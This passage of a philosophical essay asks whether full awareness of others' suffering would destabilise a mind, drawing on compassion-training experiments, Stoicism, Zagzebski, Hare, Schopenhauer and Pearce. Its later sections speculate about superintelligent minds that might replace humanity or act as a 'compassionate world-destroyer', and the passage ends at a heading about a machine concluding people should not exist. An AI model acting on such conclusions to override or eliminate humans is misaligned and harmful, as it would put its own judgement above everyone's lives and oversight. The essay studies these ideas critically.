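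Few of these studies tested the view directly by measuring whether people come to feel concern *instead of* distress. Wallmark, Safarzadeh and colleagues (2012) did so in *Promoting Altruism Through Meditation*. They assigned 20 people to eight weeks of Buddhist meditation and 22 to a waiting list, and measured how far each person's empathic concern outweighed their personal distress. They found only a trend in the expected direction, but with so few participants, they could easily have missed a modest effect.

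There is better evidence that trained people help more. For *Short-Term Compassion Training Increases Prosocial Behavior in a Newly Developed Prosocial Game*, Leiberg, Klimecki and Singer (2011) devised a computer game in which two players search for treasure in a maze, and a player can get stuck behind a gate unless the other gives up a key. Players helped more after compassion training but not after memory training. This matters because overwhelmed people tend to withdraw, and these players did not. But the worst thing players faced in the game was a locked gate. In another experiment that Klimecki and Singer describe, people who had taken a meditation course were more likely to give up a seat to someone on crutches, and a mindfulness course worked as well as a compassion course.

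Health workers would be a much better test, since they meet real suffering for years and many of them burn out. Ashar and colleagues cite research in which compassion training reduced burnout in medical staff, and Singer says that researchers are now applying such training to health workers and teachers. But a fall in burnout would not settle whether compassion keeps awareness intact, because people can also protect themselves by seeing less, as the Danish hospice nurse did when she took refuge in "technical busyness" from what the family was going through.

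### Does compassion dim awareness?

Compassion, too, may make others' suffering bearable by reducing awareness of it. Somebody who fills her mind with warmth has less attention left for how bad things are. If that is why she feels better, she is no longer fully aware, and we can't learn from her calm what full awareness does to a mind.

Ricard's account gives the objection some support. He writes that "each atom of suffering was replaced by an atom of love", and that he imagined taking the children in his arms and bathing them in tenderness. But nobody was holding the children in the documentary. In the empathy session he pictured them as they were, abandoned and in pain, and in the compassion session he pictured them being comforted. One would expect the second picture to be easier to bear. Ricard could answer that he never forgot the real situation and was only rehearsing what he would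 do in it. Even if so, his steadiness depended partly on imagining help, and a mind aware of all suffering would know that most of it goes unrelieved.

Defenders of compassion reply that it keeps attention on the sufferer, and they have some evidence. In the 2012 study, negative feelings did not fall. Lutz, Brefczynski-Lewis and colleagues (2008), in *Regulation of the Neural Circuitry of Emotion by Compassion Meditation*, played sounds of distress to expert and novice meditators while they generated compassion. According to Klimecki and Singer's summary, the experts' middle insula responded more strongly than the novices', which would be surprising if long practice had made them insensitive to suffering.

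In *Visual Attention to Suffering After Compassion Training*, Weng, Lapate and colleagues (2018) measured attention more directly by tracking people's eyes. They compared two weeks of compassion training with two weeks of training in reappraisal, a technique for reducing unpleasant feelings by reinterpreting their cause. In the scanner, both groups looked at photographs of people in pain and of people in ordinary situations. The compassion group silently wished the people well, while the reappraisal group told themselves, for example, that an injured person was an actor in a film.

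The compassion group spent 54.2 per cent of the time looking at the key parts of the distressing pictures, such as wounds and faces, and 50.7 per cent looking at the equivalent parts of the ordinary ones. The reappraisal group's figures were 53.3 and 55.0 per cent. The compassion group showed this preference for looking at suffering before the training as well as after it, so the effect came from adopting a compassionate attitude rather than from two weeks of practice. Members of the group whose preference grew most also tended to show a drop in activity in the right anterior insula and in the amygdala, which responds to threatening and otherwise important things.

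Weng and colleagues take this as a sign that compassion lets people look at suffering more calmly, but they call the findings preliminary because only 12 people in each group had usable eye-tracking data. The two groups also did not differ significantly in how long they looked at the distressing pictures, although one group was denying that the injuries were real. A person can apparently look at a wound while telling herself that it is make-up. Looking is therefore not enough for awareness, and the reply that compassionate people keep looking doesn't answer the objection. The drop in insula activity could even support the objection, since the insula is active when people share pain.

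Compassion still seems a better candidate than reappraisal. Klimecki and Singer describe a study by Engen and Singer in which experienced meditators used each technique on the distressing clips. Reappraisal reduced negative feelings more, while compassion increased positive feelings more. The amygdala was also more active during compassion than during reappraisal. Someone who can bear suffering only by believing it is fake is not fully aware of it. A compassionate person doesn't need that false belief, although warmth sometimes makes them less aware of the details.

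A claim in Singer's review makes the objection harder to answer. She says that most people respond to suffering with empathy first and compassion afterwards, but that experts like Ricard can go straight to compassion without any empathic response. If Sharing is true, an expert who does this skips the step by which people grasp how bad suffering is. He may be very kind and quite steady, but he lacks the awareness that was supposed to destabilise him.

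### What would decide it

To find out whether compassion dims awareness, researchers would have to measure awareness separately from distress. They could film people describing something terrible that had happened to them and ask these speakers to rate, moment by moment, how bad they felt. Observers would watch the films and estimate the speakers' ratings, and would also rate their own distress. If *s* is a speaker's rating and *e* is an observer's estimate of it, the researchers could fit a line:

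*e* = *a* + *b* × *s*

The slope *b* shows how well the observer tracks changes in the speaker's suffering. An observer who gives the same estimate whatever the speaker feels has a slope of zero. The intercept *a* shows whether she guesses too high or too low overall.

The researchers would then randomly assign observers to training in compassion, empathy, reappraisal or memory, and test them again. If compassion reduces awareness, *b* should shrink or the estimates should fall below the speakers' ratings. If it leaves awareness intact, the line should stay where it was. The observers' own distress would distinguish the two versions of the view. If compassion helps people carry shared pain, their distress should still rise with the speaker's, but they should keep watching. If compassion replaces shared pain, their distress should rise less steeply while their estimates stay accurate. The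 reappraisal group, who would pretend the speaker was an actor, would test whether the experiment can detect reduced awareness. If it couldn't detect it in them, it probably couldn't detect it in anyone.

The films would also need to be longer, and there would need to be more of them. Limit is a claim about what happens as suffering accumulates, and a few minutes of silent clips provide almost no evidence about that. If observers trained in compassion were still accurate and steady after a hundred speakers, while those trained in empathy had begun to misjudge people or asked to leave, the view would have real support, at least for human minds and a hundred sufferers.

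Even if an observer estimated every rating correctly, wished every speaker well and felt none of their pain, people would disagree about what this showed. Defenders of compassion would say that she knows how bad the suffering is and can bear it. Anyone who accepts Sharing would say that she predicts the ratings very well but doesn't know the suffering they represent.

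## The view that suffering can be fully known without being felt

The Stoic philosopher Seneca would have found nothing missing in an observer who judges everyone's suffering correctly but feels none of it. People who agree with him deny Sharing, the premise that a mind must share someone's suffering to grasp fully how bad it is. If they are right, the argument that full awareness would destabilise any mind fails at its first step, however much strain sharing would cause.

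### Helping without weeping

In the second book of *On Clemency*, Seneca calls pity a disorder of the mind, brought on by the sight of other people's misery, and compares it to weak eyes that water at the sight of someone else's sore ones. His wise man comforts people who are weeping without weeping himself. He holds out a hand to the shipwrecked, takes in exiles, frees captives, returns children to their weeping mothers and even buries criminals, all "with a calm mind and unaltered expression of countenance."

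Most of Seneca's reasons are about conduct, but one is about knowledge. A helper has to see the situation clearly, and he thinks "nothing clear and true can flow from a disturbed source." Sorrow, he says, makes people bad at judging where things stand and at thinking of remedies. The experience of Halpern, a physician, is evidence both for and against his view. She caught her paralysed patient's hopelessness and put it down to her own inexperience, which supports Seneca, but the feeling turned out to be a clue to what the patient felt.

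A bigger problem with the wise man's calm is that it depends on the Stoic belief that only vice is truly bad for a person, and that illness, exile and bereavement are not. He can stay calm beside a grieving mother because he thinks nothing truly bad has happened to her. Anyone who rejects Stoic ethics will say that he has underestimated her loss, much as the volunteers in the reappraisal group underestimated an injured person's suffering when they told themselves that the person was an actor. His calm therefore doesn't show that someone can grasp how bad suffering is without feeling it.

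In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom reaches a similar conclusion without the Stoic theory of value. He argues that feeling other people's pain is a capricious guide to action that clouds judgement and can even lead to cruelty. He distinguishes it from cognitive empathy, a "more coldblooded process", and from compassion, a "more distanced love and kindness" (quoted in *The dark side of empathy*, Yale Alumni Magazine). He told an interviewer that the best therapists, doctors and philanthropists "don't feel the suffering of others" (*Against Empathy*, Stanford Social Innovation Review).

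Bloom is mainly asking what makes people do good, not what they know. A surgeon may operate better if she feels nothing, yet have only a rough idea of what her patient is going through. His example of therapists is more relevant, since a therapist who didn't understand her clients would not be much good. But therapists have had griefs and fears of their own, so we can learn little from their success about what a mind could know if it had never felt anything bad.

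*Feeling No Pain*, a review in The American Scholar, argues that the book fails to make its case, partly because most people who talk about empathy don't mean feeling another person's pain. Masterson (2020), in *Against Bloom*, defends Adam Smith's idea of fellow-feeling and disputes that people would, or could, be better off without empathy. Neither objection establishes Sharing, because people might need shared feeling to live well together and still be able to understand some pains without it.

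In a 1952 article, the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act right is to say that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. This observer seems to have both full awareness and complete calm. According to a summary from the Swiss university EPFL, he knows every nonmoral fact and is omnipercipient, disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. "Omnipercipient" means that he can vividly imagine everything he knows, presumably including all suffering, from toothaches to famines.

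Firth stipulated that such an observer could stay calm, rather than arguing for it, because he wanted to explain what moral words mean. By "dispassionate" he meant only lacking emotions directed at particular individuals as such, like jealousy and personal hatred, so an observer who felt equal horror at everybody's pain could qualify. Someone "otherwise normal" might not be able to vividly imagine every act of torture in history without horror. Rankin (2010), in *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory*, argues that an ideal moral judge ought to be passionate anyway, because passion supplies the motive to act.

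### Mary and the toothache

Philosophers who accept Sharing can appeal to Frank Jackson's thought experiment about a scientist called Mary. In the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's retelling in *Omnisubjectivity*, Mary has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she learns every physical fact from black-and-white books and television. When she leaves and sees colours, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that the physical facts are not all the facts.

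Suppose Mary has never felt pain either. She can trace every nerve signal in a man with toothache and predict what he will say and how much he would pay a dentist. Then she gets a toothache. It would be natural for her to think, "So *that* is what he was complaining about." If she has learned something about how bad toothache is, then she did not fully know his suffering before, even though she had all the facts.

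But Mary needed only a toothache of her own, not the patient's. A week later, with her tooth fixed, she can sit comfortably beside the next patient and know what he is going through. Remembering a toothache puts very little strain on anybody. The thought experiment shows at most that a mind must have felt pain at some time, whereas Sharing requires it to share each sufferer's pain.

The philosophers David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow offered an explanation of Mary's case that widens this gap. They suggested that she gains abilities, such as recognising and imagining red, rather than knowledge of a new fact. Someone who can imagine a toothache keeps that ability while thinking about something else. But full awareness is continuous, so a fully aware mind would have to use the ability all the time, and imagining a pain vividly enough may be painful.

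The theologian Charles Hartshorne thought that even God would need more than the facts to know suffering. *Is Divine Relativity Possible?* (Simoni-Wastila, 1999) quotes him asking what it could mean to know what sorrow is "but never to have sorrowed". The paper compares a God who had only reports about the world to the man in John Searle's thought experiment, who produces fluent Chinese by following rule books without understanding it. This seems right about a mind that has never felt anything, but Mary understands something of pain by the time her tooth is fixed.

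Simoni-Wastila adds that someone who has felt enough pain to know what pain is in general may still not know the exact nature and extent of a particular pain. Mary would learn very little about burns from one toothache, and even less about the death of a child. She could fill some of the gaps by extrapolating, since a person who has had a mild burn and a severe toothache can probably form some idea of a severe burn. But her guesses would be worst about the most extreme suffering, which she would most need to get right. So a mind might need to have felt a great many kinds of pain in the past, though this still wouldn't require it to feel them now.

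### Feeling everything from the inside

Zagzebski gives a more direct argument for Sharing. She doesn't assume that Mary learns a new fact when she leaves the room, only that her state of mind changes. An all-knowing God would have to know what the change consists in, and Zagzebski holds that "the only way to distinguish qualia is to have them" (qualia are the ways experiences feel). She proposes that God knows creatures through something like perfected empathy. If A has what she calls perfect total empathy with B, then whenever B is in a conscious state:

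1. A is conscious that B is in that state.
2. A takes this as a reason to acquire the state too.
3. A acquires an accurate copy of it, in both quality and strength.
4. A is aware that it is a copy.

A being with perfect total empathy for every conscious creature, down to the bats and the fish, is omnisubjective.

Zagzebski argues that a copy of an emotion is an emotion, and that a copy of a sensation is a sensation or something very much like one. God's copy of a man's toothache would therefore hurt. If a copy can hurt, making it might also add a sufferer to the world. But a mind can copy a judgement without accepting it, so an omnisubjective mind would feel everyone's pain without sharing their delusions. If the man is convinced that his dentist hates him, for example, God can represent that conviction without thinking it true.

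She doesn't say whether a copy of a desire is itself a desire. This matters because much of what is bad about pain seems to be wanting it to stop. Some patients given morphine report that they still have the pain but it no longer bothers them. If a copied wish for relief is not a real wish, an omnisubjective mind might have billions of pains without being bothered by any of them, and it is doubtful that this would count as suffering.

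Zagzebski accepts that strong shared feeling has drawbacks for human beings. Someone who feels a friend's grief as strongly as the friend does may understand the situation no better than the friend. She still thinks that someone who feels only a weak copy of an emotion fails to grasp part of it. She and Seneca may both be right if a calm observer understands the situation better than someone who shares the grief, but understands the grief less well.

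Zagzebski concedes that an empathiser's copy of an emotion is never quite exact, because the empathiser knows that it is a copy. This must also be true of God's copy of a pain. Somebody in agony does not think of the pain as a copy, and would probably be relieved to think so. God therefore misses what it is like to have no way out, unless he loses the thought that his pain is a copy. In that case he has mistaken another's pain for his own, which is closer to emotional contagion than to knowledge.

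In a later book, also called *Omnisubjectivity*, Zagzebski (2023) describes God as present in a person's pain and grasping it as that person does. In a subsequent article, she concludes that God is a "co-subject" of all her own conscious states. That would remove the problem with copies, because there would be one pain with two subjects. But whether two subjects can share a pain is at least as hard a question as whether a pain can be perfectly copied, and no human being has ever knowingly shared one in this way.

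### Would a suffering God be overwhelmed?

Until at least the nineteenth century, the Christian churches taught almost unanimously that God is impassible, meaning he cannot suffer. *The Passibility of God* (Chow, 2018) describes how many theologians have since come to believe that he suffers out of compassion. Their arguments are mostly about love, but also about knowledge.

Mullins (2022), in *Closeness with God*, gives the example of Ben, who is miserable because his mother has terminal cancer. To empathise with him, Sally must be aware that he is miserable, aware of what misery feels like, and aware, because of something about Ben himself, of what it is like for him. Mullins argues that an impassible God, who is always in undisturbed bliss, could meet only the first of these conditions. He compares this God to a psychopath, who knows what other people feel but doesn't feel it with them.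 The comparison fails to distinguish between knowing about a feeling, sharing it, and caring about the person who has it. Psychopaths alarm most people because they don't care about others, whereas the God of the tradition does.

Chow argues that an all-knowing God need not be any worse off for what he knows, because suffering is an evil but knowing about an evil is not. This is plausible for knowing that a war has begun, but less clearly true of knowing what a wound feels like. Someone who accepts Sharing will reply that nobody can fully know suffering without undergoing some. Chow treats the contrast between knowing and suffering as evident, so it can't settle the matter against them.

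In *Does God Suffer?* (First Things), the theologian Thomas Weinandy argues that love, not suffering, is at the heart of compassion. A God who doesn't suffer has no pain of his own to relieve, so he can act purely for the sufferer's sake. Batson makes a similar point about people in personal distress.

Theologians who believe that God suffers disagree about how severely. Hartshorne called God "the cosmic sufferer", who endures infinitely more evil than people can imagine. Bertrand Brasnett wrote that people who turn away from God cause him "unending pain and enduring agony". Chow reports Richard Creel's reply that such a God would be the highest object of pity. Believers would want to pray for him, but it is unclear whom they would pray to. They could also hurt him on purpose. Other theologians hold that God's joy overwhelms the pain, or that the pain is slight. Creel thinks this would mean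 that God loves people, but not very much.

A God could be pitiable without breaking down. Hartshorne's God feels everyone's pain and does not fall ill, go numb or give up his purposes, which amounts to denying Limit. Creel objects that this God would be hard to worship. Weinandy comes closer to predicting a breakdown when he writes that a God who had to readjust to every person at every moment would be caught in "an unending internal emotional whirligig", which recalls De Vignemont and Singer's "permanent emotional turmoil". He also thinks a suffering God would be trapped in evil along with everyone else, but his reason is that God would belong to the same order of being as the evil, not that God would feel too much pain.

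Simoni-Wastila worries instead that one mind could not hold so much feeling. He doubts that God could fully feel one person's horror and another's ecstasy at the same time, or know what it is like to be limited and ignorant while knowing everything. For example, a child may be terrified before an operation because she doesn't know whether she will wake up. A mind that knows she will wake can represent her terror, but it is hard to see how it could be terrified in the way she is. If this makes it impossible to share everyone's feelings exactly, then no mind could be fully aware in this sense, so none could be destabilised by such awareness.

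Zagzebski can answer that God copies the child's ignorance without being ignorant, just as he copies judgements without making them. But the child's terror depended on not knowing that all would be well. If God feels that terror while knowing that all will be well, his feeling is at best an odd copy of the child's.

Some defenders of a suffering God therefore hold that he does not fully share others' feelings. Mullins (2020), in *Omnisubjectivity and the problem of creepy divine emotions*, examines the objection that perfect empathy would give God emotions he ought not to have, and John Peckham denies that God feels all the feelings of others indiscriminately. Suffering can raise this problem too, because anyone who shares an envious man's misery exactly must also share his envy.

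### A thousand people who want relief

In his 1981 book *Moral Thinking*, the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare connected knowing with wanting, whereas most of these writers connect it with feeling. Hare held that a doctor who fully represents to herself a patient's preference that his pain stop will prefer just as strongly that it stop *if she were in his position*, with his preferences. If she doesn't, he thought, she hasn't fully represented what it is like for him.

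So far her preference is only about a hypothetical case. Hare also held that moral judgements are universal, so she can't treat a case differently just because somebody else is in it. When she makes a moral decision, she has to give the patient's preference the same weight as her own.

Now let there be 1,000 patients, each wanting relief at strength 8 on some common scale. The doctor acquires 1,000 conditional preferences of strength 8, and the total weight in favour of relief is

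1,000 × 8 = 8,000.

If relieving the patients requires 200 nurses to give up a free day, and each nurse objects at strength 5, their objections total 1,000. The weight for relief is greater, so the doctor should ask the nurses to come in. With only 100 patients, the weight for relief would be 800, and the nurses should have their day off. The doctor's preferences change with the number of people suffering. If a mind registered that number only by feeling, its response could not keep increasing once its own pain had reached a maximum.

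An 8 measures the strength of the doctor's preference about a position she is not in, and none of these figures measures how she feels. A patient the night before surgery may want an anaesthetic about as strongly as she would if the surgeon had started without one, even though she is not in pain. The doctor could have a thousand such preferences without being distressed. The 8,000 is a weight in a decision, and nobody has to feel it, just as nobody feels the 2*x* of pain in C. S. Lewis's room with two toothaches. Hare's principle also answers Rankin's worry about motivation, because it gives the doctor a strong motive without any passion.

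However, the principle covers only what follows from fully representing a preference, not what fully representing one involves. If the doctor can represent a pain only by feeling it, she will have felt a thousand pains before she adds them up. Hare shows that the motive need not be distressing, but he leaves open whether the understanding behind it must be.

The principle itself, which the philosopher Allan Gibbard named "conditional reflection", is also open to doubt. A smoker who is trying to give up may know exactly how badly he will crave a cigarette tonight, and want now *not* to be given one. He seems to understand the craving fully without having a matching preference. Relief from pain is an easier case for Hare, since few people who foresee their own agony hope that nobody will stop it, though a man who thinks he deserves to suffer might.

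### An evaluator who knows too much

Richard Brandt and Peter Railton both defended versions of the view that what is good for a person is what she would want if she had full and vivid information. On this view, a woman would be better off as a nun than as a surgeon if she would choose that life for herself knowing what both lives were like. These full-information theories require an evaluator with something close to full awareness, if only of the lives open to one person, and critics have asked what state of mind she would be in.

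Gibbard imagined a squeamish man who vividly realised what people's insides are like. The man might develop a crippling neurosis, and his new aversion to company would be a poor guide to how he should live. David Velleman pointed out that people can represent the same facts in many ways, which motivate them differently. A famine can appear as a column of figures, a photograph or a film with sound, and it isn't clear which, if any, would count as the full and vivid version, or that the most upsetting one is the most accurate.

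David Sobel asked how the evaluator would get her information. Reports might leave out what a life is like from the inside, which is the problem Mary had. If she lives each life in turn, the first will have changed her before she starts the second. She could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but Sobel feared that this might drive her insane. Connie Rosati argued that the traits a person needs to appreciate one life can prevent her from appreciating another. Someone trusting enough to know what an innocent life is like can't also have the suspicion of someone everyone has betrayed.

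Gibbard and Sobel come closest in this literature to claiming that full awareness would destabilise a mind, since both describe a breakdown caused by information. But both have human evaluators in mind, and a defender could specify an evaluator tough enough to cope. That would not answer Rosati's objection, because toughness doesn't make trust and suspicion compatible. Like Simoni-Wastila, she gives a reason to think that no single mind could know every life from the inside.

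### Which kind of knowledge the argument needs

To know someone's suffering fully might mean having every fact about it right, including how long it lasts, how it compares with other pains and what the sufferer would give up to end it. A person can know all this without feeling the suffering, as Mary could have known it about toothache before she ever had one.

Full awareness might also mean knowing what the suffering is like. Mary's case suggests that this requires some experience of pain, probably of several kinds, but it doesn't require sharing anyone's present pain. A woman who has had kidney stones can know what someone with a kidney stone is going through while feeling well herself.

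Sharing is true if fully knowing a pain means having it, or a perfect copy of it, at its exact strength and for as long as it lasts. But then it is true almost by definition, and the argument shows only that a mind in everyone's pain would be in a great deal of pain. The more interesting original claim was about what would happen to a mind that grasped *how bad* the suffering of others is.

A defender of Sharing can say that this grasp fades along with the pain. A month after her kidney stone, the woman may hesitate over the price of a drug she would have spent her savings on at the time. Perhaps only someone in pain keeps an accurate sense of how bad it is. This may well be true of human beings, but only because human memory is faulty. Suppose the woman remembered perfectly, and always weighed a kidney stone against other pains exactly as she would while having one. She would no longer be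 hurting, but it seems she could still correctly answer any question about how bad it was.

Sharing is probably false in the sense that the claim needs. Only a weaker requirement remains, which is that a mind must have felt some bad things at some time. Meeting it could be very unpleasant, but a mind would need to feel a toothache only once to understand a thousand people with the same sort of toothache. The strain would depend on how many kinds of suffering there are, not on how many people suffer, and a mind could go through the kinds one at a time.

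## The view that full awareness would change what a mind wants

Some people expect full awareness of others' suffering to change what a mind wants. They think the mind would stay coherent, and they don't predict illness or numbness, but they expect that grasping how bad suffering is would change its idea of what is worth doing. A mind that had learned every kind of suffering and remembered each one perfectly might be quite calm and still not want what it wanted before.

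Philosophers who hold this view disagree about what such a mind would want instead. The nineteenth-century German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer thought it would give up wanting altogether. David Pearce, a British philosopher who campaigns to abolish suffering through biotechnology, thinks it would become incapable of wanton cruelty. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher of mind, has imagined a benevolent machine that concludes there should be no more people. All three describe minds that understand suffering far better than we do, so something besides that understanding probably accounts for the minds' different aims.

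### Taking on the pain of the world

In *The World as Will and Representation*, Schopenhauer describes a world that from the outside consists of separate things in space and time. Its inner nature is will, a blind striving that appears in stones and plants as well as in people (section 54). Space and time make this one will look like many individuals, so a sufferer and a bystander are separate only in appearance, which he compares to a veil.

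In section 66 (Haldane and Kemp translation, Project Gutenberg), Schopenhauer says that some people see through the veil better than others. A bad man takes the separation between himself and others to be absolute, while a just man sees enough to do them no harm. A good man may live on very little of a large income and give the rest to the poor, because he "makes less distinction than is usually made between himself and others." Schopenhauer thinks someone who sees even more clearly will die for strangers if enough of them are in danger, because he has no reason to prefer his own life to theirs.

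In section 68, Schopenhauer claims that a person who sees through the veil completely regards every creature's suffering as his own, takes on the pain of the whole world, and then turns away from life, though one might expect him to help the most. He renounces sex, property and comfort, and eventually wanting itself. In *Schopenhauer's Moral Philosophy*, Welchman writes that Schopenhauer identifies the complete quieting of the will with nirvana.

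Resignation is a change of aims rather than a breakdown. Schopenhauer says that saints of every faith have borne torture gladly, which people who are breaking down don't do, because the will to live in them had suppressed itself. Resignation looks more like withdrawal, since the saint also stops striving, but he stops because he sees suffering so clearly, not because he has grown numb to it.

Schopenhauer also has a reason for thinking that concern for everyone is easier on the nerves than concern for oneself. Good and bad luck even out over a large number of people, he says, so an interest spread across all of them causes less anxiety than an interest concentrated on one. Statistics bears him out up to a point. Suppose each person's wellbeing goes up and down by about 10 points from day to day, independently of everyone else's. The average over 10,000 people then moves by only about

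10 ÷ √10,000 = 0.1 points.

An egoist faces swings of 10 points a day, while someone who identifies equally with all 10,000 people, and feels their average, has almost nothing to be nervous about. But an average can be very steady and very low, and Schopenhauer admits that knowing the general lot of mankind does not make the good man joyful. A mind that felt the total instead would have a much rougher time than the egoist, because the total moves by about 10 × √10,000 = 1,000 points a day.

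### Why resign instead of helping?

Someone who takes everyone's pain as their own has a strong reason to relieve it. Schopenhauer's conclusion that such a person would turn to resignation therefore needs the further premise that relief is hopeless because suffering is part of the nature of life.

In section 59 of *The World as Will and Representation*, Schopenhauer proposes to cure an optimist by taking him round hospitals, prisons, torture chambers, battlefields and places of execution. The optimist could reply with examples of happiness. Schopenhauer foresaw that a list of horrors would look one-sided, so he rests his case on a general argument. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, summarises it as the claim that we are trapped in cycles of need and boredom, which produce endless suffering. Whether or not this is true, a person could know exactly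 how bad everyone's suffering is and still think that much of it was avoidable.

In section 54, Schopenhauer describes someone who has understood that the will in him is the will in everything, but has not yet recognised that lasting suffering is essential to life. This person faces death without fear and wants life just as it is. So seeing through the separateness of persons can lead someone to embrace life or to renounce it, depending on whether they also share Schopenhauer's pessimism.

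A second premise is that persons are not really separate, and awareness of suffering doesn't establish that either. A dentist may know exactly how much a tooth hurts and still be sure that it is the patient's tooth. De Vignemont and Singer even make this distinction between self and other a condition of empathy. Schopenhauer's saint would be mistaken on this point unless Schopenhauer's metaphysics is right.

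Schopenhauer's metaphysics also causes trouble for his ethics. According to Hassan's *Virtue & The Problem of Egoism in Schopenhauer's Moral Philosophy*, he held that only compassion gives an action moral worth and that self-interested actions have none. If the beggar and I are the same being, my giving him money seems self-interested. Schopenhauer could answer that self-interest normally means acting for the sake of the individual one appears to be, and the giver no longer does that. This answer seems fair, but it leaves a puzzle about the final stage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arthur Schopenhauer* describes his outlook as one in which people reduce their desires to become more tranquil and better disposed towards everyone, but someone who no longer wanted anything would also no longer want the beggar to eat.

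### A mind that feels your pain as its own

Pearce expects awareness to produce kindness. Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, describes a "full-spectrum superintelligence", a mind that would probably descend from ours through genetic engineering. It would understand the formal side of other minds, such as what they believe and how they reason, and also what it is like to be them. His model is mirror-touch synaesthesia, an uncommon condition in which people feel on their own bodies what they see happening to someone else's. (He says that such a person may feel your cut finger as acutely as you do, which is a matter for experiment.) His argument goes roughly like this:

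1. To represent a pain adequately, a mind must feel it as if it were its own.
2. A mind that feels a pain as its own will not inflict it wantonly.
3. A full-spectrum superintelligence represents everyone's pain adequately.

Therefore, a full-spectrum superintelligence would not wantonly hurt anyone.

The first premise is a version of Sharing. If Sharing is false, as the case of the woman who perfectly remembers her kidney stone suggests, a mind might be fully aware of suffering yet lack the motive Pearce relies on.

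The second premise is plausible mostly because of the word "wantonly". People put up with their own pain when they think it is worth it, as when they have root canals or run marathons. A mind that felt your pain as its own might hurt you for the same sort of reason. Pearce doesn't promise much more than this. A mind could replace everyone without hurting anyone, and he says that the superintelligence might turn your matter and energy into a "blissful smart angel". He also doubts that it would want human beings to go on existing in their present form.

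A superintelligence that shared others' pain might care most about ending its own discomfort, as people in personal distress do. If it could rewrite itself, it might find it much simpler to stop feeling other people's pain than to relieve the pain of billions. Pearce could reply that it would then, by definition, no longer be a full-spectrum superintelligence, but that gives us no reason to expect such a mind to remain one.

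Pearce's hopes for the future make the first premise awkward for him too. He wants genetic engineering to make unpleasant experience physically impossible. A superintelligence built that way could never feel agony, so by his own standard it could not represent agony adequately. This would matter for as long as anything still suffered, and Pearce once speculated that the last bad experience on Earth might occur centuries from now, perhaps in an obscure deep-sea invertebrate. Until then, the superintelligence would have to suffer itself or fail to understand the remaining suffering fully.

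Pearce grants that most people alive today would find mutual mind-reading a "traumatic ordeal", because many human thoughts are ill-natured. He expects most relationships to collapse in acrimony if people could read each other's thoughts, unless everyone was permanently on something like MDMA (ecstasy). This is a different danger from being broken by full awareness of others' suffering. A man who learned what his colleagues thought of him might be devastated without sharing any of their pain.

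### People who know and don't care

Pearce himself raises the objection that sociopaths know their victims suffer and don't care. Schopenhauer similarly says that most ordinary people know of a great deal of suffering nearby and do nothing about it, because helping would require some self-denial. The wicked take direct pleasure in other people's suffering, and a cruel man has to know that his victim is in pain to enjoy it.

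Both philosophers reply that such people lack the right kind of knowledge. Pearce thinks sociopaths understand that others suffer but not how it feels, and that normal people share this deficit to some extent. Schopenhauer distinguishes abstract knowledge, which people can pass on in words, from intuitive knowledge, which each person has to reach alone. He holds that only intuitive knowledge makes anyone good, and that deeds are its proper expression.

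Schopenhauer calls works of love the "inevitable symptom" of the right knowledge. On this view, anyone who fails to help must lack that knowledge, so nobody could be a counterexample. As with the claim that people never tire of compassion, we need a way to tell who has the knowledge without relying on how kind they are.

One such test is whether a person has been through the thing himself. Someone who suffered a brutal initiation last year knows what it was like, and he may still put this year's recruits through it. Pearce could say that he only remembers the pain and isn't feeling it now. That is a good reply if a fully aware mind feels everyone's pain as it happens. But if full awareness doesn't require sharing others' pain, a fully aware mind could know what the pain is like without feeling it, and be as callous as this man.

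G Gordon Worley III raises a different objection in a comment under Pearce's *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, an excerpt from the 2012 essay posted on the blog Qualia Computing. He points out that the argument assumes a superintelligence would model others as humans do, with the same machinery it uses to model itself. Without that assumption, he sees no reason to expect this kind of empathy. A mind could keep its models of other people separate from whatever sets its goals, much as a chess player can work out what her opponent wants without wanting it too.

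The blog's author replied that a mind of this kind could be extremely powerful, and might even decide the future, but would not be full-spectrum, because it would not understand every subjective point of view. This protects Pearce's conclusion by narrowing its scope, but leaves open whether a mind with very accurate knowledge of suffering would be kind. The author added that a full-spectrum mind would not be deceived by the ordinary view of personal identity and so, if rational, would aim at the wellbeing of all sentient creatures. This is close to Schopenhauer's premise that persons are not really separate.

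Pearce would accept part of Worley's point. He thinks digital computers cannot be unified subjects of experience, so his argument is not a reason to trust them. In the 2012 essay he warns that an unfeeling machine might fill the world with bliss or misery without understanding the significance of either.

### The bridge between two brains

In their interview *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*, Pearce and Raal (2025) discuss a sceptic who says that Pearce's agony feels bad to Pearce but isn't objectively bad. Pearce suggests connecting the sceptic's brain to his own with a reversible bridge through the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. He says the sceptic would then feel how bad the agony was and would act accordingly.

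The sceptic would act, but he might just disconnect the bridge. He already accepted that agony is bad for whoever has it, and now he has confirmed this by feeling it himself. Once the bridge is gone, he can believe that Pearce's agony is as bad as it felt and still ask why he should do anything about it.

Pearce's answer relies on an argument from outside the experience itself. He argues that no point of view is privileged, and that the feeling of being special is an illusion that helps people pass on their genes. Since suffering is bad for him, he reasons, it must be bad for anyone, anywhere. A superintelligence that could "impartially weigh" every perspective would then pull everybody's hand out of the fire, as he pulls out his own. The conclusion follows if the superintelligence is impartial, but impartiality is a principle it needs in addition to its knowledge, as R. M. Hare's doctor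 did.

Pearce goes further than impartiality. He is a negative utilitarian: roughly, he thinks reducing suffering matters more than anything else. He says he would press an off-switch for all suffering if there were one, though in practice he wants the law to protect the sanctity of life. He recognises that this is the hardest part of his view to accept, and that people associate it with the argument for a compassionate world-destroyer. In 2012 he warned that idealists were more likely than misanthropes to wipe out humanity, because a compassionate negative utilitarian with the right technical skills might take direct action, which would be an extreme case of goal change.

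But awareness of pain does not make anyone a negative utilitarian. Pearce concedes that if feeling agony shows that it is bad, feeling pleasure seems to show that it is good. A classical utilitarian, who counts pleasure and pain alike, might conclude from the same experiences that the universe should be converted into pure bliss. Raal, who leans towards classical utilitarianism, says he would choose this over a universe without life, and even Pearce agrees.

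### A machine that concludes we should not exist

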